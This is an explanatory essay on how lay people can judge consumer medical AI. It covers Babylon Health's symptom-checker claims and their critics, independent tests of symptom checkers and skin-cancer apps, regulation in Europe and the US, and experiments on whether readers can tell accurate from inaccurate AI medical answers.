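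With so few cases, a score of 78% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 65% to 88%, so the software's true rate might have been below the 72% pass mark. A pass mark is the lowest score a candidate can pass with, so beating it doesn't show that the software beat the average doctor. The medical informatics professor Enrico Coiera (2018) pointed out in *Paper Review* that Babylon's software earned credit for having the right condition in its top three, whereas candidates presumably had to name the right one. The 72% was also the pass mark for the whole exam, while Babylon tested its software only on questions about diagnosis.

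Razzaki and colleagues wrote in their paper that the result did not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam, but most patients would have seen Babylon's claim in the news rather than read the paper. *Medical Advice From a Bot*, an article in the magazine Undark, later reported Babylon's response that some media outlets might have misinterpreted the claim. That may be fair to the scientists, but Parsa himself made the "flying colours" remark.

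Babylon's claims sounded as if physicians endorsed them because they were made at the Royal College of Physicians, which had helped with the study. But the college, the Royal College of General Practitioners and the British Medical Association all questioned the claims afterwards, Undark reported. A user who had noticed only the venue would have been wrong about the college's view.

### Seven doctors and a hundred cases

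The paper's main experiment was more careful than the exam. The software was a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to link diseases to risk factors and symptoms. Babylon took the frequency of each disease from epidemiological data where it could, and asked doctors to estimate how often each disease causes each symptom. The software calculated which diseases best explained what a user had entered, and chose the follow-up questions that would best distinguish between them.

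For triage, the software estimated the likely harm of each possible piece of advice. It multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm the advice would do if the user had that disease, then added up the results. It added a penalty for urgent advice so that it would not send everyone to hospital.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 3% chance of a heart attack and that staying at home with one causes 100 units of harm. The expected harm of staying at home is then 3 units. The software advises calling an ambulance if the penalty for doing so is 2 units, but staying at home if the penalty is 4. This one setting, which users never see, can therefore determine how many emergencies an app misses. Babylon added fixed rules that always advised urgent care for "red-flag" combinations of symptoms.

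Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes for the test. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients and consulted the software and up to four of seven hired GPs. A senior doctor from outside the company then judged the diagnoses without knowing whether a person or the software had produced them, and set the range of acceptable triage advice for each case. The last column of the table leaves out Doctor B, who did much worse at diagnosis than the others.

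| Result on the vignettes | Babylon's software | Average of seven doctors | Average without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right condition was on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of listed conditions that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Triage advice was safe | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Triage advice was neither too urgent nor too relaxed | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

Coiera pointed out that without Doctor B, the worst performer, the doctors as a group beat the software on every measure of diagnosis. Babylon replied that all the doctors were registered and saw real patients, and that the software still performed much like Doctors A and D. Both points are reasonable, and dropping the worst doctor after seeing the scores could bias the comparison. But a result that depends on one doctor out of seven cannot establish much about doctors in general.

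Babylon's lead on safe triage remains when Doctor B is excluded. But the software gave unsafe advice in 3 cases out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%, a range that includes the seven doctors' average of 6.9%. The outside judge found the software's list of conditions acceptable in 83% of cases, a lower share than for any doctor except B. Coiera had worried that the Babylon GPs who served as extra judges might favour the software, but one of them accepted only 52% of its lists, compared with 84% of the doctors' lists.

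His objection to the choice of cases is harder to answer. Every vignette described a condition the software already covered, and it did not cover skin conditions, pregnancy or children's illnesses. People at home don't know which illnesses their app leaves out. Razzaki and colleagues said the doctors may have benefited from the same restriction, because they had to choose their diagnoses from the software's list. That makes the comparison fairer, but the cases are no closer to real use. Coiera goes too far, though, in comparing the experiment to testing software on the data used to build it, because the researchers had kept the test cases separate from those that shaped the model.

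Coiera developed his criticism with two colleagues in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018). They wrote that Babylon had not offered convincing evidence that its system could beat doctors "in any realistic situation", and that it might do significantly worse. One of their reasons was that doctors, not lay users, had entered the symptoms. They also credited the company with describing its system in fair detail, and thought it might be better than the average symptom checker.

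Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018) printed a reply from Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri. He wrote that the study was a pilot and was never meant to claim that the AI outperformed doctors in natural settings. He said it deliberately over-represented rare diseases, and that the company was already conducting a larger real-world study.

In November 2020, Baker, Perov and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the first study, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*. It reported the same experiment from June 2018, but added confidence intervals for the doctors' averages and left out the exam result. The nine authors, eight of them current or former Babylon employees, again called for studies with real patients.

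The result could also mislead users because Babylon announced it before releasing the version it had tested. In August 2020, Babylon (2020) again announced a result for unreleased software, saying that a new AI had scored higher than 32 of 44 GPs on written cases but was not in the public app. A patient who read either announcement and then opened the app would have been using different software.

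### What independent tests found

Independent researchers usually test symptom checkers with vignettes too. Someone types the details of each case into each app, following rules for questions the vignette doesn't answer. The researchers then count how often the app's diagnosis and advice match the correct answers. The method is cheap and lets them compare many apps fairly on the same cases.

In the best-known audit of this kind, published in the BMJ in 2015, Hannah Semigran and colleagues ran 23 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. A third of the vignettes described emergencies, a third described patients who needed a doctor less urgently, and a third described patients who needed no care. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first 34% of the time and gave the right triage advice 57% of the time.

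Five years later, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues put the same 45 cases to 22 apps in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022). Diagnosis had improved somewhat, with the median app naming the right condition first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5% in 2015. Median triage accuracy had not improved, at 55.8% compared with 59.1%. They also had answers from lay people who judged the same cases without an app.

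| Decision | Median app, 2015 | Median app, 2020 | Median lay person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 85.7% | 51.9% | 73.3% |
| Other cases recognised as not emergencies | 82.1% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Right about whether any professional care was needed | 73.3% | 72.6% | 75.9% |

The apps had become less cautious and raised fewer false alarms, but the median app in 2020 missed almost half the emergencies, more than the median lay person did. Four apps beat the median lay person at telling emergencies from other cases, and five beat the median lay person at deciding whether someone needed care at all, but none did both.

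A good diagnosis also does not guarantee good triage. Even when the apps in 2020 listed the right condition first, their advice on urgency was wrong 38% of the time. The database of symptoms and diseases that makes an app look knowledgeable is therefore only part of what keeps its users safe.

Babylon's own result on the BMJ audit's cases was much better. Its software named the right condition first in 21 of 30 cases, or 70%, and had it in the top three in 29. Three doctors averaged 75.3% and 90.3% on the same two measures. Babylon had left out 15 of the 45 vignettes, mostly because the software did not cover those conditions. If all 15 counted as failures, its score for naming the condition first would fall to 47%. Johri objected that the 2015 audit had also tested each app only on the cases relevant to it, so comparing the lower figure with the other apps' scores would be unfair. The lower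 figure is still closer to what a user with any of the 45 complaints could expect.

One weakness of these scores, whoever runs the test, is that the person entering the symptoms already has a tidy account of the case. Schmieding and colleagues had a research assistant without clinical training enter their cases, while Babylon used GPs. In both tests, someone had already decided which symptoms mattered, which lay users normally have to do themselves. Schmieding and colleagues cite a study in which lay people entered the same information in different ways, and they warn that vignettes may overestimate accuracy in ordinary use. Only trials in which lay people use the tools themselves can measure how much accuracy is lost.

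The other weakness is that the software's safety score depended on who set the standard. Babylon asked the outside judge and three of its own GPs what triage advice would be acceptable for its 100 cases. The same software answers were 97% safe by the judge's standard but only 81% safe by the strictest GP's. The doctors' score fell further, from 93.1% to 75.3%, so the stricter standard did not make the software look worse relative to them. But the size of both drops shows that a single safety percentage means little unless readers know which standard was used.

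A company that tests its own product also chooses which cases to include, which version to test and whether an answer counts as right if the correct condition is among the top three suggestions. In 2016 Babylon compared an earlier checker with doctors and nurses on 102 vignettes, and reported 90.2% accuracy and 100% safety, according to IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*. A year later the magazine Wired UK tested several symptom checkers with help from Hamish Fraser and David Wong, who co-wrote the Lancet letter. Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses, including asthma and shingles, Undark reported. The two tests used different cases, so their results do not strictly conflict. But a buyer who saw only the company's figure would have been far too confident, as we would expect from Goldman's example of drug-company studies.

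### The doctor with the videos

The most persistent critic was David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London. From 2017 he posed as a patient, recorded the chatbot's answers and posted the videos on Twitter under the name Dr Murphy. In one video, the patient was a 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump, and the chatbot listed osteoporosis among the most likely causes. In another test, a 59-year-old female smoker reported sudden chest pain and nausea, and the chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack. When he changed only the sex to male, it also suggested heart problems and advised going to an emergency room or calling an ambulance.

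Watkins made his name public in February 2020, at a debate at the Royal Society of Medicine. He presented the case of a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had central chest pain at rest. The chatbot had suggested gastritis without raising the risk of a heart problem.

Babylon responded with a press release that called him a "troll". The company said he had run about 2,400 tests and reported fewer than 100 results as concerning. It accepted 20 of these as genuine errors and said it had fixed them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for ‘2,400 Twitter troll tests’*. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) reported that the company also argued that people had used the tool millions of times and no patient had reported harm.

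The 20 errors in 2,400 tests (0.8%) do not give the chatbot's error rate, because Watkins chose the cases and Babylon decided which answers were errors. His videos also cannot show how often the chatbot failed ordinary users. In *Can you trust AI symptom checkers* (2019), experts for the consumer group Which? criticised Babylon for allowing up to six hours before seeking help with possible meningitis, which the company defended as appropriate, and criticised Ada for not suggesting meningitis at all. Yet Ada was one of the four apps that beat the median lay person on emergencies in 2020, so one poor answer may not reflect an app's overall performance.

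Babylon's argument from the absence of complaints is even weaker. Even the better of the two invented apps in the opening section would make about 2,000 dangerous misses in a million uses. If nobody had reported harm after millions of uses, the most likely explanation is that people rarely trace harm back to an app or report it when they do. Babylon had just acknowledged 20 errors that did not come to light through patients.

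The videos offered evidence that lay people could judge. Few patients can assess a Bayesian network, but most know that chest pain in an older smoker might be a heart attack. They don't need a statistical study to see that a tool that fails to mention this has failed at something basic. For users who came across it, Watkins's criticism was therefore useful in a way that the dispute over Doctor B was not.

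### What the regulator knew

Watkins had also been writing to the CQC and the MHRA since 2017. He told the BMJ in 2020 that he was dissatisfied with their replies, and neither had taken regulatory action. No single body was responsible for AI in healthcare. The MHRA regulated the safety of devices, the CQC oversaw how providers used them, and two other bodies covered research and value for money. New European rules were due to move many health apps from class I into a higher category in May 2020, but they never took effect in Britain, which had left the EU.

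In December 2020, after a meeting with Watkins, the MHRA wrote to him that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". It added that several fell outside its remit. The public learned of the letter from the press three months later. In *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021), Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about the product's safety and had imposed no penalties. The company said it complied with the highest standards, had passed several independent assessments, and was seeking European certification although Brexit meant it no longer needed to.

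The regulator could still have had doubts even if all of that was true. The MHRA kept its concerns confidential, although the registration was public, so a patient who took its silence as approval would have been mistaken and could not have found out by asking. In May 2021 the MHRA refused a request for its correspondence with doctors about Babylon. *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021) explains that the law prohibited disclosure.

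### The collapse

Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 by merging with a shell company, and its shares later lost more than 99% of their value. Revenue reached $1.1 billion in 2022, but losses in the first three months of 2023 were $63.2 million, double those of a year earlier. *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2023) reports that a rescue merger failed in August 2023, and that the company abruptly left the United States and sold its British clinical services to the American firm eMed. The division that owned the symptom checker went into administration, a British insolvency procedure.

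Babylon collapsed for financial reasons, so neither the collapse nor its earlier valuation of over $2 billion is evidence of how accurate the chatbot was. Alison Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that the company used the NHS's legitimacy to stay in the news long enough to keep raising money. If so, the NHS's name helped persuade investors as well as patients, and neither group had a published error rate from real use to weigh against it.

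GP at Hand carried on after Babylon's UK insolvency. According to *GP at Hand ‘not impacted’ by Babylon UK insolvency*, the practice expected to keep treating about 100,000 NHS patients, and the administrators told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it was a "completely separate" partnership. The practice had always held the NHS contract.

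## Ten skin-cancer apps: store pages, official approvals and biopsy results

Babylon's patients could see the health service's name beside the company's. Someone worried about a mole who looks for help in Apple's or Google's app store usually has less to go by. She finds names like "AI dermatologist" and "AI skin scanner", each with a star rating, some reviews, a price and perhaps a disclaimer. She photographs the spot instead of typing symptoms, and the app returns a level of risk or the name of a skin disease. The store page doesn't show how often the app is wrong, so she is in the same position as users of other symptom checkers.

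Ouellette and Rao (2022), in *Usefulness of Smartphones in Dermatology*, counted 632 dermatology apps in the two stores, 395 of them for patients. Only some of the 632 are mole checkers.

Outsiders can test skin-cancer apps more easily than most symptom checkers. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the spot under a microscope, gives a much firmer answer than doctors can usually give about a headache or a cough. A tester therefore needs little more than photographs of spots with their biopsy results.

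### The Northwestern test

A group led by the dermatologist Murad Alam of Northwestern University published such a test in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on December 1, 2026. According to Хусаинов (2026), in *Ни одно из 10 приложений для проверки родинок не распознало рак кожи*, the group found 16 apps in the two stores. Six had disappeared by the spring of 2026, and the researchers tested the other ten. They used photographs from Northwestern's clinics and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, which showed 110 harmless lesions (abnormal spots or growths) and 83 cancerous or precancerous ones, including 20 melanomas. Melanomas make up about 4% of skin cancers but cause up to 75% of skin cancer deaths, according to Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*.

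Alam's group set targets for an app to flag at least 90% of the dangerous lesions and clear at least 80% of the harmless ones. The ranges in the table come from Гоменюк (2026), *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*.

| Measure | Target | Range across the ten apps | Apps that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 42.2% to 96.4% | 2 |
| Specificity | 80% | 0% to 80% | 1 |
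| Both | | | 0 |

The most sensitive app flagged 80 of the 83 dangerous lesions, while the least sensitive flagged 35. The least specific app flagged all 110 harmless lesions. The two apps that reached the sensitivity target did so by marking almost every photograph as suspicious.

Two apps caught all 20 melanomas, but their specificity was no higher than 15%. Another app missed all 20. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who did not work on the study, called this "incredibly scary" in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026). Alam considers a confident all-clear for a melanoma the greatest risk, much worse than a false alarm.

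A perfect score on 20 melanomas does not rule out a worrying miss rate, because an app that catches 86% of melanomas in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. By the same arithmetic, the app that missed all 20 very probably catches fewer than one melanoma in seven.

The test was easier for the apps than home use in one way, because the photographs came from clinics and people's own pictures are likely to be worse. Even clinicians can struggle to take a usable one. In a Dutch study that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, an app called SkinVision could not assess 45% of the lesions, although clinicians had photographed each of them up to five times. The test was also harder in one way, because every harmless lesion in the Northwestern set had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to take a biopsy. Ordinary moles are probably easier to recognise as harmless, so the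 apps may raise fewer false alarms at home than they did in the test.

Users can find out for themselves whether an app calls everything cancer, but not whether it misses melanomas, which is the more dangerous fault. Suppose someone photographs ten moles that her doctor has already called harmless. An app with 10% specificity would flag at least eight of them about 93% of the time, while an app with 80% specificity would almost never flag that many. An app that misses melanomas would clear all ten, as a good app might, so this test would not expose it.

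Many of these apps don't last long enough to form a reputation. Freeman and colleagues identified six apps by name in the research up to April 2019, and only one was still available when they wrote. Someone who looks up tests of mole checkers will therefore find results for products she can't download, and perhaps none for the one on her phone. The apps that last also change with each update.

### Stars, prices and well-known names

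Star ratings would help people choose an app if more accurate apps had higher ratings. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) reports both ratings and accuracy for four apps. Shah and Agarwal took 102 images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, half of them cancers, from a Stanford collection, and Shah uploaded each one without knowing the diagnosis. They also wanted to include AI Dermatologist, but it returned error messages for most images.

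| App | Stars | Price | Cancers flagged, of 51 | Harmless lesions cleared, of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 4.9 on iPhone, 4.8 on Android | Free | 30 | 41 |
| Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne | 4.1 | $6 a week | 26 | 31 |
| Rash ID | 3.3 | $5 a week | 22 | 33 |
| Rash Detector | 1.0 | $9.99 a week | 17 | 42 |

The four apps rank in the same order by stars as by cancers flagged. This is a point in favour of ratings, though with four apps it would happen by chance one time in 24. The two rankings no longer match when harmless lesions count too. The app with one star correctly sorted 59 of the 102 images into cancer or not cancer and the app with 4.1 stars sorted 57, compared with about 51 expected from tossing a coin.

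Even if star ratings rank the apps correctly, they don't show whether the best one is good enough. ChatGPT had almost five stars and missed 21 of 51 cancers. Most of its ratings presumably come from people who have never used it to check a mole.

Because few photographed moles are cancers, even an app that called every mole harmless would please nearly all its users. The few with cancer might not learn of the mistake for months, and by then hardly any would go back to change a review. Many of these apps also had fewer than 30 ratings in 2013, according to Live Science's *Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer*. At a 2% rate of cancer, the chance that none of 30 raters had a cancer for the app to miss is slightly better than even.

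Price was no better a guide. Rash Detector, the most expensive app at more than $500 over a year, flagged the fewest cancers, and the free app flagged the most.

An average rating can also hide differences between users. The four apps together named the exact disease in 25.0% of images of the lightest skin and 18.4% of images of the darkest. With so few images, the gap is too small to show much about any one app. For one image of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, on dark skin, three of the four apps diagnosed the same harmless discolouration and the fourth diagnosed a bruise. A user who trusted those three apps because they agreed could have been falsely reassured.

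*A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much newer than GPT-4o and were two of the strongest general models at the time. In October, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch showed both models images of 200 biopsied lesions and asked them to choose among six diagnoses for each. GPT-6 Astra was right on 84 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 85. An image-recognition network that Google had published in 2015, and that Lynch had trained on skin images for about twenty minutes, was right on 125. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 8 of the 30 melanomas, Claude Fable 5.1 identified 11 and the old network 13.

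Some of these wrong answers would have done little harm. GPT-6 Astra called 14 of the melanomas basal cell carcinoma, another cancer that would send the patient to a doctor. But both general models judged one early invasive melanoma, on an ear, to be a harmless growth that needed no follow-up. Lynch had also given them an image taken through a dermatologist's magnifying lens, which someone at home would not have. The old network had an advantage because Lynch trained it on images from the same archive that released the test set, although he removed the test patients first. The comparison still shows that a company's reputation for excellent general models is weak evidence of how well they judge moles, because skill at this task depends heavily on training for it.

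Disclaimers help even less. In a study published in *JAMA Dermatology* in January 2013, three of four apps classed at least 30% of melanomas as unconcerning. The study warned that relying on such apps could delay diagnosis, even though the apps carried notices that they were for educational purposes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Consumer smartphone apps not accurate for melanoma detection*. Such notices also conflict with the reason people use the apps, which is usually to find out whether a strange mole is dangerous.

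### What an alarm is worth

Even if a developer put a sensitivity of 95% on its store page, the chance that an alarm is right would also depend on the app's specificity and on how common cancer is among the moles that people photograph. Most people would take the 95% to be that chance. The table shows the actual chance for three invented apps, assuming that each checks 1,000 moles and that 20 of them (2%) are cancers. The first app resembles the Northwestern apps that flagged nearly everything, and the second just meets both of the Northwestern targets.

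| Per 1,000 moles, 20 of them cancers | 95% sensitivity, 10% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 45% sensitivity, 80% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 882 | 196 | 196 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 2.1% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Cancers cleared | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Harmless moles cleared | 98 | 784 | 784 |
| Chance of cancer after an all-clear | 1.0% | 0.25% | 1.4% |

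When the first app flags a mole, the chance of cancer is about 2%, the same as before the user took the photograph, so the alarm gives her no new information. If she turned out to be one of the 19 people with cancer, she might still praise the app for flagging her mole, and she would have no way of knowing that it flags nine moles out of ten.

The second app would be useful even though only about 8% of its alarms are right, because it flags 214 people, who include 18 of the 20 with cancer. An all-clear from it lowers the chance of cancer from 2% to about 0.3%. An all-clear from the third app lowers it only to 1.4%, too small a drop to justify cancelling an appointment.

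These figures depend on the person's risk. If a mole has been growing and changing colour, the chance of cancer might be 20% rather than 2%. An alarm from the second app would then be right about 53% of the time, but an all-clear would still leave a 3% chance of cancer, which is higher than the average user's chance before taking a photograph. An all-clear is therefore least reassuring for the people at highest risk, and someone with a changing mole should see a doctor whatever the app's result.

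By the same arithmetic, a developer could advertise an accurate test result and still mislead users. In Shah and Agarwal's test, 95 of the apps' 152 alarms were right, or 63%. The share was that high because half the images showed cancers. If only 2% had, about 3% of the alarms would have been right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### The European CE mark

Users can't work any of this out from the store page, so it matters whether someone else has. In Europe the obvious sign is the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. When Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence, two mole apps on the market had one. They found three studies that had tested SkinVision's accuracy against a diagnosis, but no published, peer-reviewed study of the other app, TeleSkin's skinScan. Users could not tell from the mark which app had been studied.

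The mark meant so little because the apps counted as class 1 devices. Physics World's *smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* explains that this low-risk category also includes plasters and reading glasses. Babylon's chatbot was in the same class in Britain. A wrong all-clear from a skin-cancer app can do far more harm than a faulty plaster, because it can let a melanoma spread. Freeman and colleagues concluded that the process for awarding the mark did not adequately protect the public.

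SkinVision's results were better than most rivals'. Freeman and colleagues estimated its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 78% for cancers and precancerous lesions. The studies were small, so the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 92%. Clinicians had also chosen the lesions and taken the photographs, so the reviewers expected the app to do worse when its intended users used it.

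A larger test two years later gave them some support. *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022) covers 1,204 pigmented lesions. SkinVision's sensitivity for melanoma was between 41.3% and 83.3%, depending on whether the researchers compared its results with biopsies or with a combination of other assessments. The app called lesions suspicious 27 times as often as the dermatologists did. The dermatologists said they trusted the app in 10 of 114 screenings.

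Since May 2021, a European Union regulation has put most software that informs a diagnosis in a higher risk class, and an outside body must assess it before it can carry the CE mark. Developers of older apps have until the end of 2028 to comply. Until then, two apps can show the same mark even if an outside body assessed one and only the manufacturer declared that the other met the rules.

### American regulators

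In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, and in 2020 it had not approved any mole app. FDA clearance is more informative than the old CE mark because the agency looks at evidence about a stated use, though a lay person can easily overlook what that use is. The Hospitalist describes the agency's discussion of a hypothetical skin-checking product for doctors. The company would need to make a new submission before offering it to patients, because they would face "many new, unconsidered risks". A patient alone at home cannot overrule the software or take a biopsy, as a dermatologist can. Patients therefore could not rely on an advertisement that calls an app's technology FDA-cleared unless the clearance covered use by patients.

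In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents about software it mostly leaves alone. The general wellness guidance covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. The decision support guidance covers some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis of the advice themselves, but it excludes software that analyses medical images. An app that tells a lay user whether a mole looks cancerous fits neither description, so it is still legally a medical device.

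Yet such apps are on sale. Хусаинов reports that consumer mole apps face no compulsory standard of accuracy and that nobody checks them as medical devices. Developers may be relying on the disclaimers, since an app presented as only educational can seem to fall outside the rules. Users who assume that an app store would not offer an untested medical device are wrong, and they may also be wrong to assume that it would not offer an illegal one.

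The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against false advertising once a product is on sale. In February 2015 it announced cases over MelApp and Mole Detective, whose sellers had advertised that the apps could judge the risk of melanoma accurately. Freeman and colleagues report that the commission considered this claim deceptive. Both apps left the market. The settlements barred the companies from making such claims without scientific evidence. MelApp's marketer paid $17,963, and one of Mole Detective's marketers paid $3,930.

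These cases stopped two bad products, but they give limited help to someone choosing an app now. The FTC acted two years after the 2013 study in *JAMA Dermatology* showed how badly some mole apps performed. The FTC also doesn't certify the apps it leaves alone, so the lack of a case against an app doesn't mean it has been approved, just as the British regulator's silence about Babylon wasn't an approval.

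### Seals and labelling laws

Private organisations have also offered seals of approval. The best-known one for health websites was HONcode, which the Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva introduced in 1996. A site could display it after reviewers had checked it against eight principles, which included stating the authors' qualifications, citing sources and disclosing funding. Goldman's novice would want to know about an expert's funding. But the reviewers checked how a site presented its information, not whether the information was correct, so a mole app could follow similar principles and still miss melanomas.

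The foundation stopped certifying sites in December 2022. Voluntary schemes like this one are vulnerable because someone has to keep paying for new reviews, and the readers who benefit pay nothing. A seal can also stay on a page after the reviews have stopped, and a visitor who recognises it has no reason to check.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to use terms or phrases that imply that a licensed human professional is providing an AI system's advice. The law clearly covers a chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor. It is less clear how it applies to a name like "AI dermatologist", which uses a medical title but also indicates that the adviser isn't human. Removing misleading titles is worthwhile, because they lead people to assume years of training. But the law doesn't give people a reliable way to judge an app's accuracy, and an app that renames itself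 "AI skin scanner" is no more accurate than before.

A draft bill in Utah from November 2026 goes further. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that it would require clinics to tell patients when they use certain AI systems, and would settle who is liable when AI errors harm patients, which could include developers, doctors and healthcare organisations. Liability could help users more than a notice would, because a developer who may have to pay for missed melanomas has a reason to find out how many its app misses. It would work better for skin than for most complaints, because a patient with a biopsy result and a saved all-clear has evidence of the error. But she would also have to show that the app's answer had delayed her treatment.

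### Should the rules be stricter?

The argument for stricter rules is that users can't judge an app's answer and learn little from its star rating or price. Alam's group calls for minimum standards and warnings to users. They compared ten apps using photographs of 193 lesions, which shows that checking an app need not be a huge undertaking. The argument is unusually strong for melanoma, because doctors can nearly always cure it with a small operation if they catch it early, so a false all-clear can let a curable cancer become fatal.

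The main argument against requiring approval is that it could hurt people who can't easily see a dermatologist. Shah and Agarwal thought none of the four apps they studied was fit to use alone, but they note that access to dermatologists is increasingly limited in both cities and rural areas, and that apps could help decide who needs an appointment. If approval were slow and expensive, small developers might give up and the remaining apps might cost more. Approval also applies to a particular version, and developers update their apps constantly. When the FTC acted in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in part, warning against demanding so much proof that useful and inexpensive health apps never reach people.

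The technology may well justify some of this hope. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that a modern AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. Lynch's retrained network is small enough to run in a phone's browser. A ban on mole apps would delay access to a tool this good for people with no dermatologist nearby.

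But access is valuable only if the app sorts people better than they would sort themselves, and on current evidence many apps don't. An app that flags nine moles in ten would send 901 of the 1,000 people in the table to a dermatologist, compared with 214 for an app that met both targets. In a region with few dermatologists, the first app would lengthen the queue instead of shortening it. An app that flags too few moles would keep people with cancer out of the queue. Both faults would probably do the most harm to people who can't afford to check the app's answer with a doctor.

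A fair objection is that Alam's group compared the apps with biopsies, whereas users without a doctor would compare them with their own judgement. Health authorities teach people to look for moles that are asymmetrical, have a jagged border or uneven colour, are larger than a pea, or have changed recently. Nobody tested lay people using this list on the same 193 photographs, so we don't know whether the better apps would have done better than they did. If so, even an app that fell short of both targets might help someone who has no access to a doctor, though the app that missed all 20 melanomas almost certainly would not.

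The two sides disagree more about bans than about measurement. Regulators could require every mole app to pass through the same independent test after each major update, and require its store page to show the results in plain numbers, such as how many of every 100 cancers the app misses and how many of its alarms are false. This would cost far less than full approval and would leave the apps on sale. The false-alarm figure would have to assume a realistic rate of cancer, because developers would otherwise assume a higher rate to make their apps look better. Regulators would also have to keep the test photographs secret, since a developer that obtained them could train its app on them.

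## Experiments on wording, appearance and explanations

Since few apps display an error rate, people judge an answer by its wording, by who seems to be giving it and by the reasons that come with it. Researchers can learn from interviews which of these cues people mention, but not how much each one matters, because real apps differ in all of them at once. In an experiment, they can keep the medical advice the same and change only a label, a picture, a voice or an explanation. They can also change the accuracy of the advice and test whether lay readers notice.

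### Accurate and inaccurate answers

Lay readers noticed very little difference between the medical answers they read in a study by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early large language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their combined marks, 56% of the AI answers went into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. The experiments used 30 answers from each group and 30 from doctors.

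In each of three experiments, about 100 people read ten questions, each with one answer. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right.

In the second experiment, people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

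| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| I understand the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| It is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

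Readers rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

According to the figures in the first row, if an AI answer has a 50% chance of being accurate, a lay reader's judgment that it is valid raises that chance to only about 52%. A rejection lowers it to about 28%, which is a larger change, but readers rejected only about 9 in 100 of the AI answers.

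One of the questions shows how a weak answer can sound sensible. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied that this air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and that the treatment is a drainage tube. The AI answered that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed". Someone who doesn't know where the air comes from will probably read this as commendable caution.

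The comparison is weaker evidence against doctors than it seems, because the doctors were typing answers on a website. Some of their answers contained spelling mistakes, and one began by repeating the patient's question. Readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI answers, which may explain much of the difference in ratings. Readers might well have rated a doctor in a clinic higher.

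The "low-accuracy" answers may also have been better than their name suggests. An answer fell into that group even if three of the four physicians had marked it "maybe" and the other "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have lowered their ratings. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know it found no significant difference. Some readers who trusted a "low-accuracy" answer may therefore have been less mistaken than they seem.

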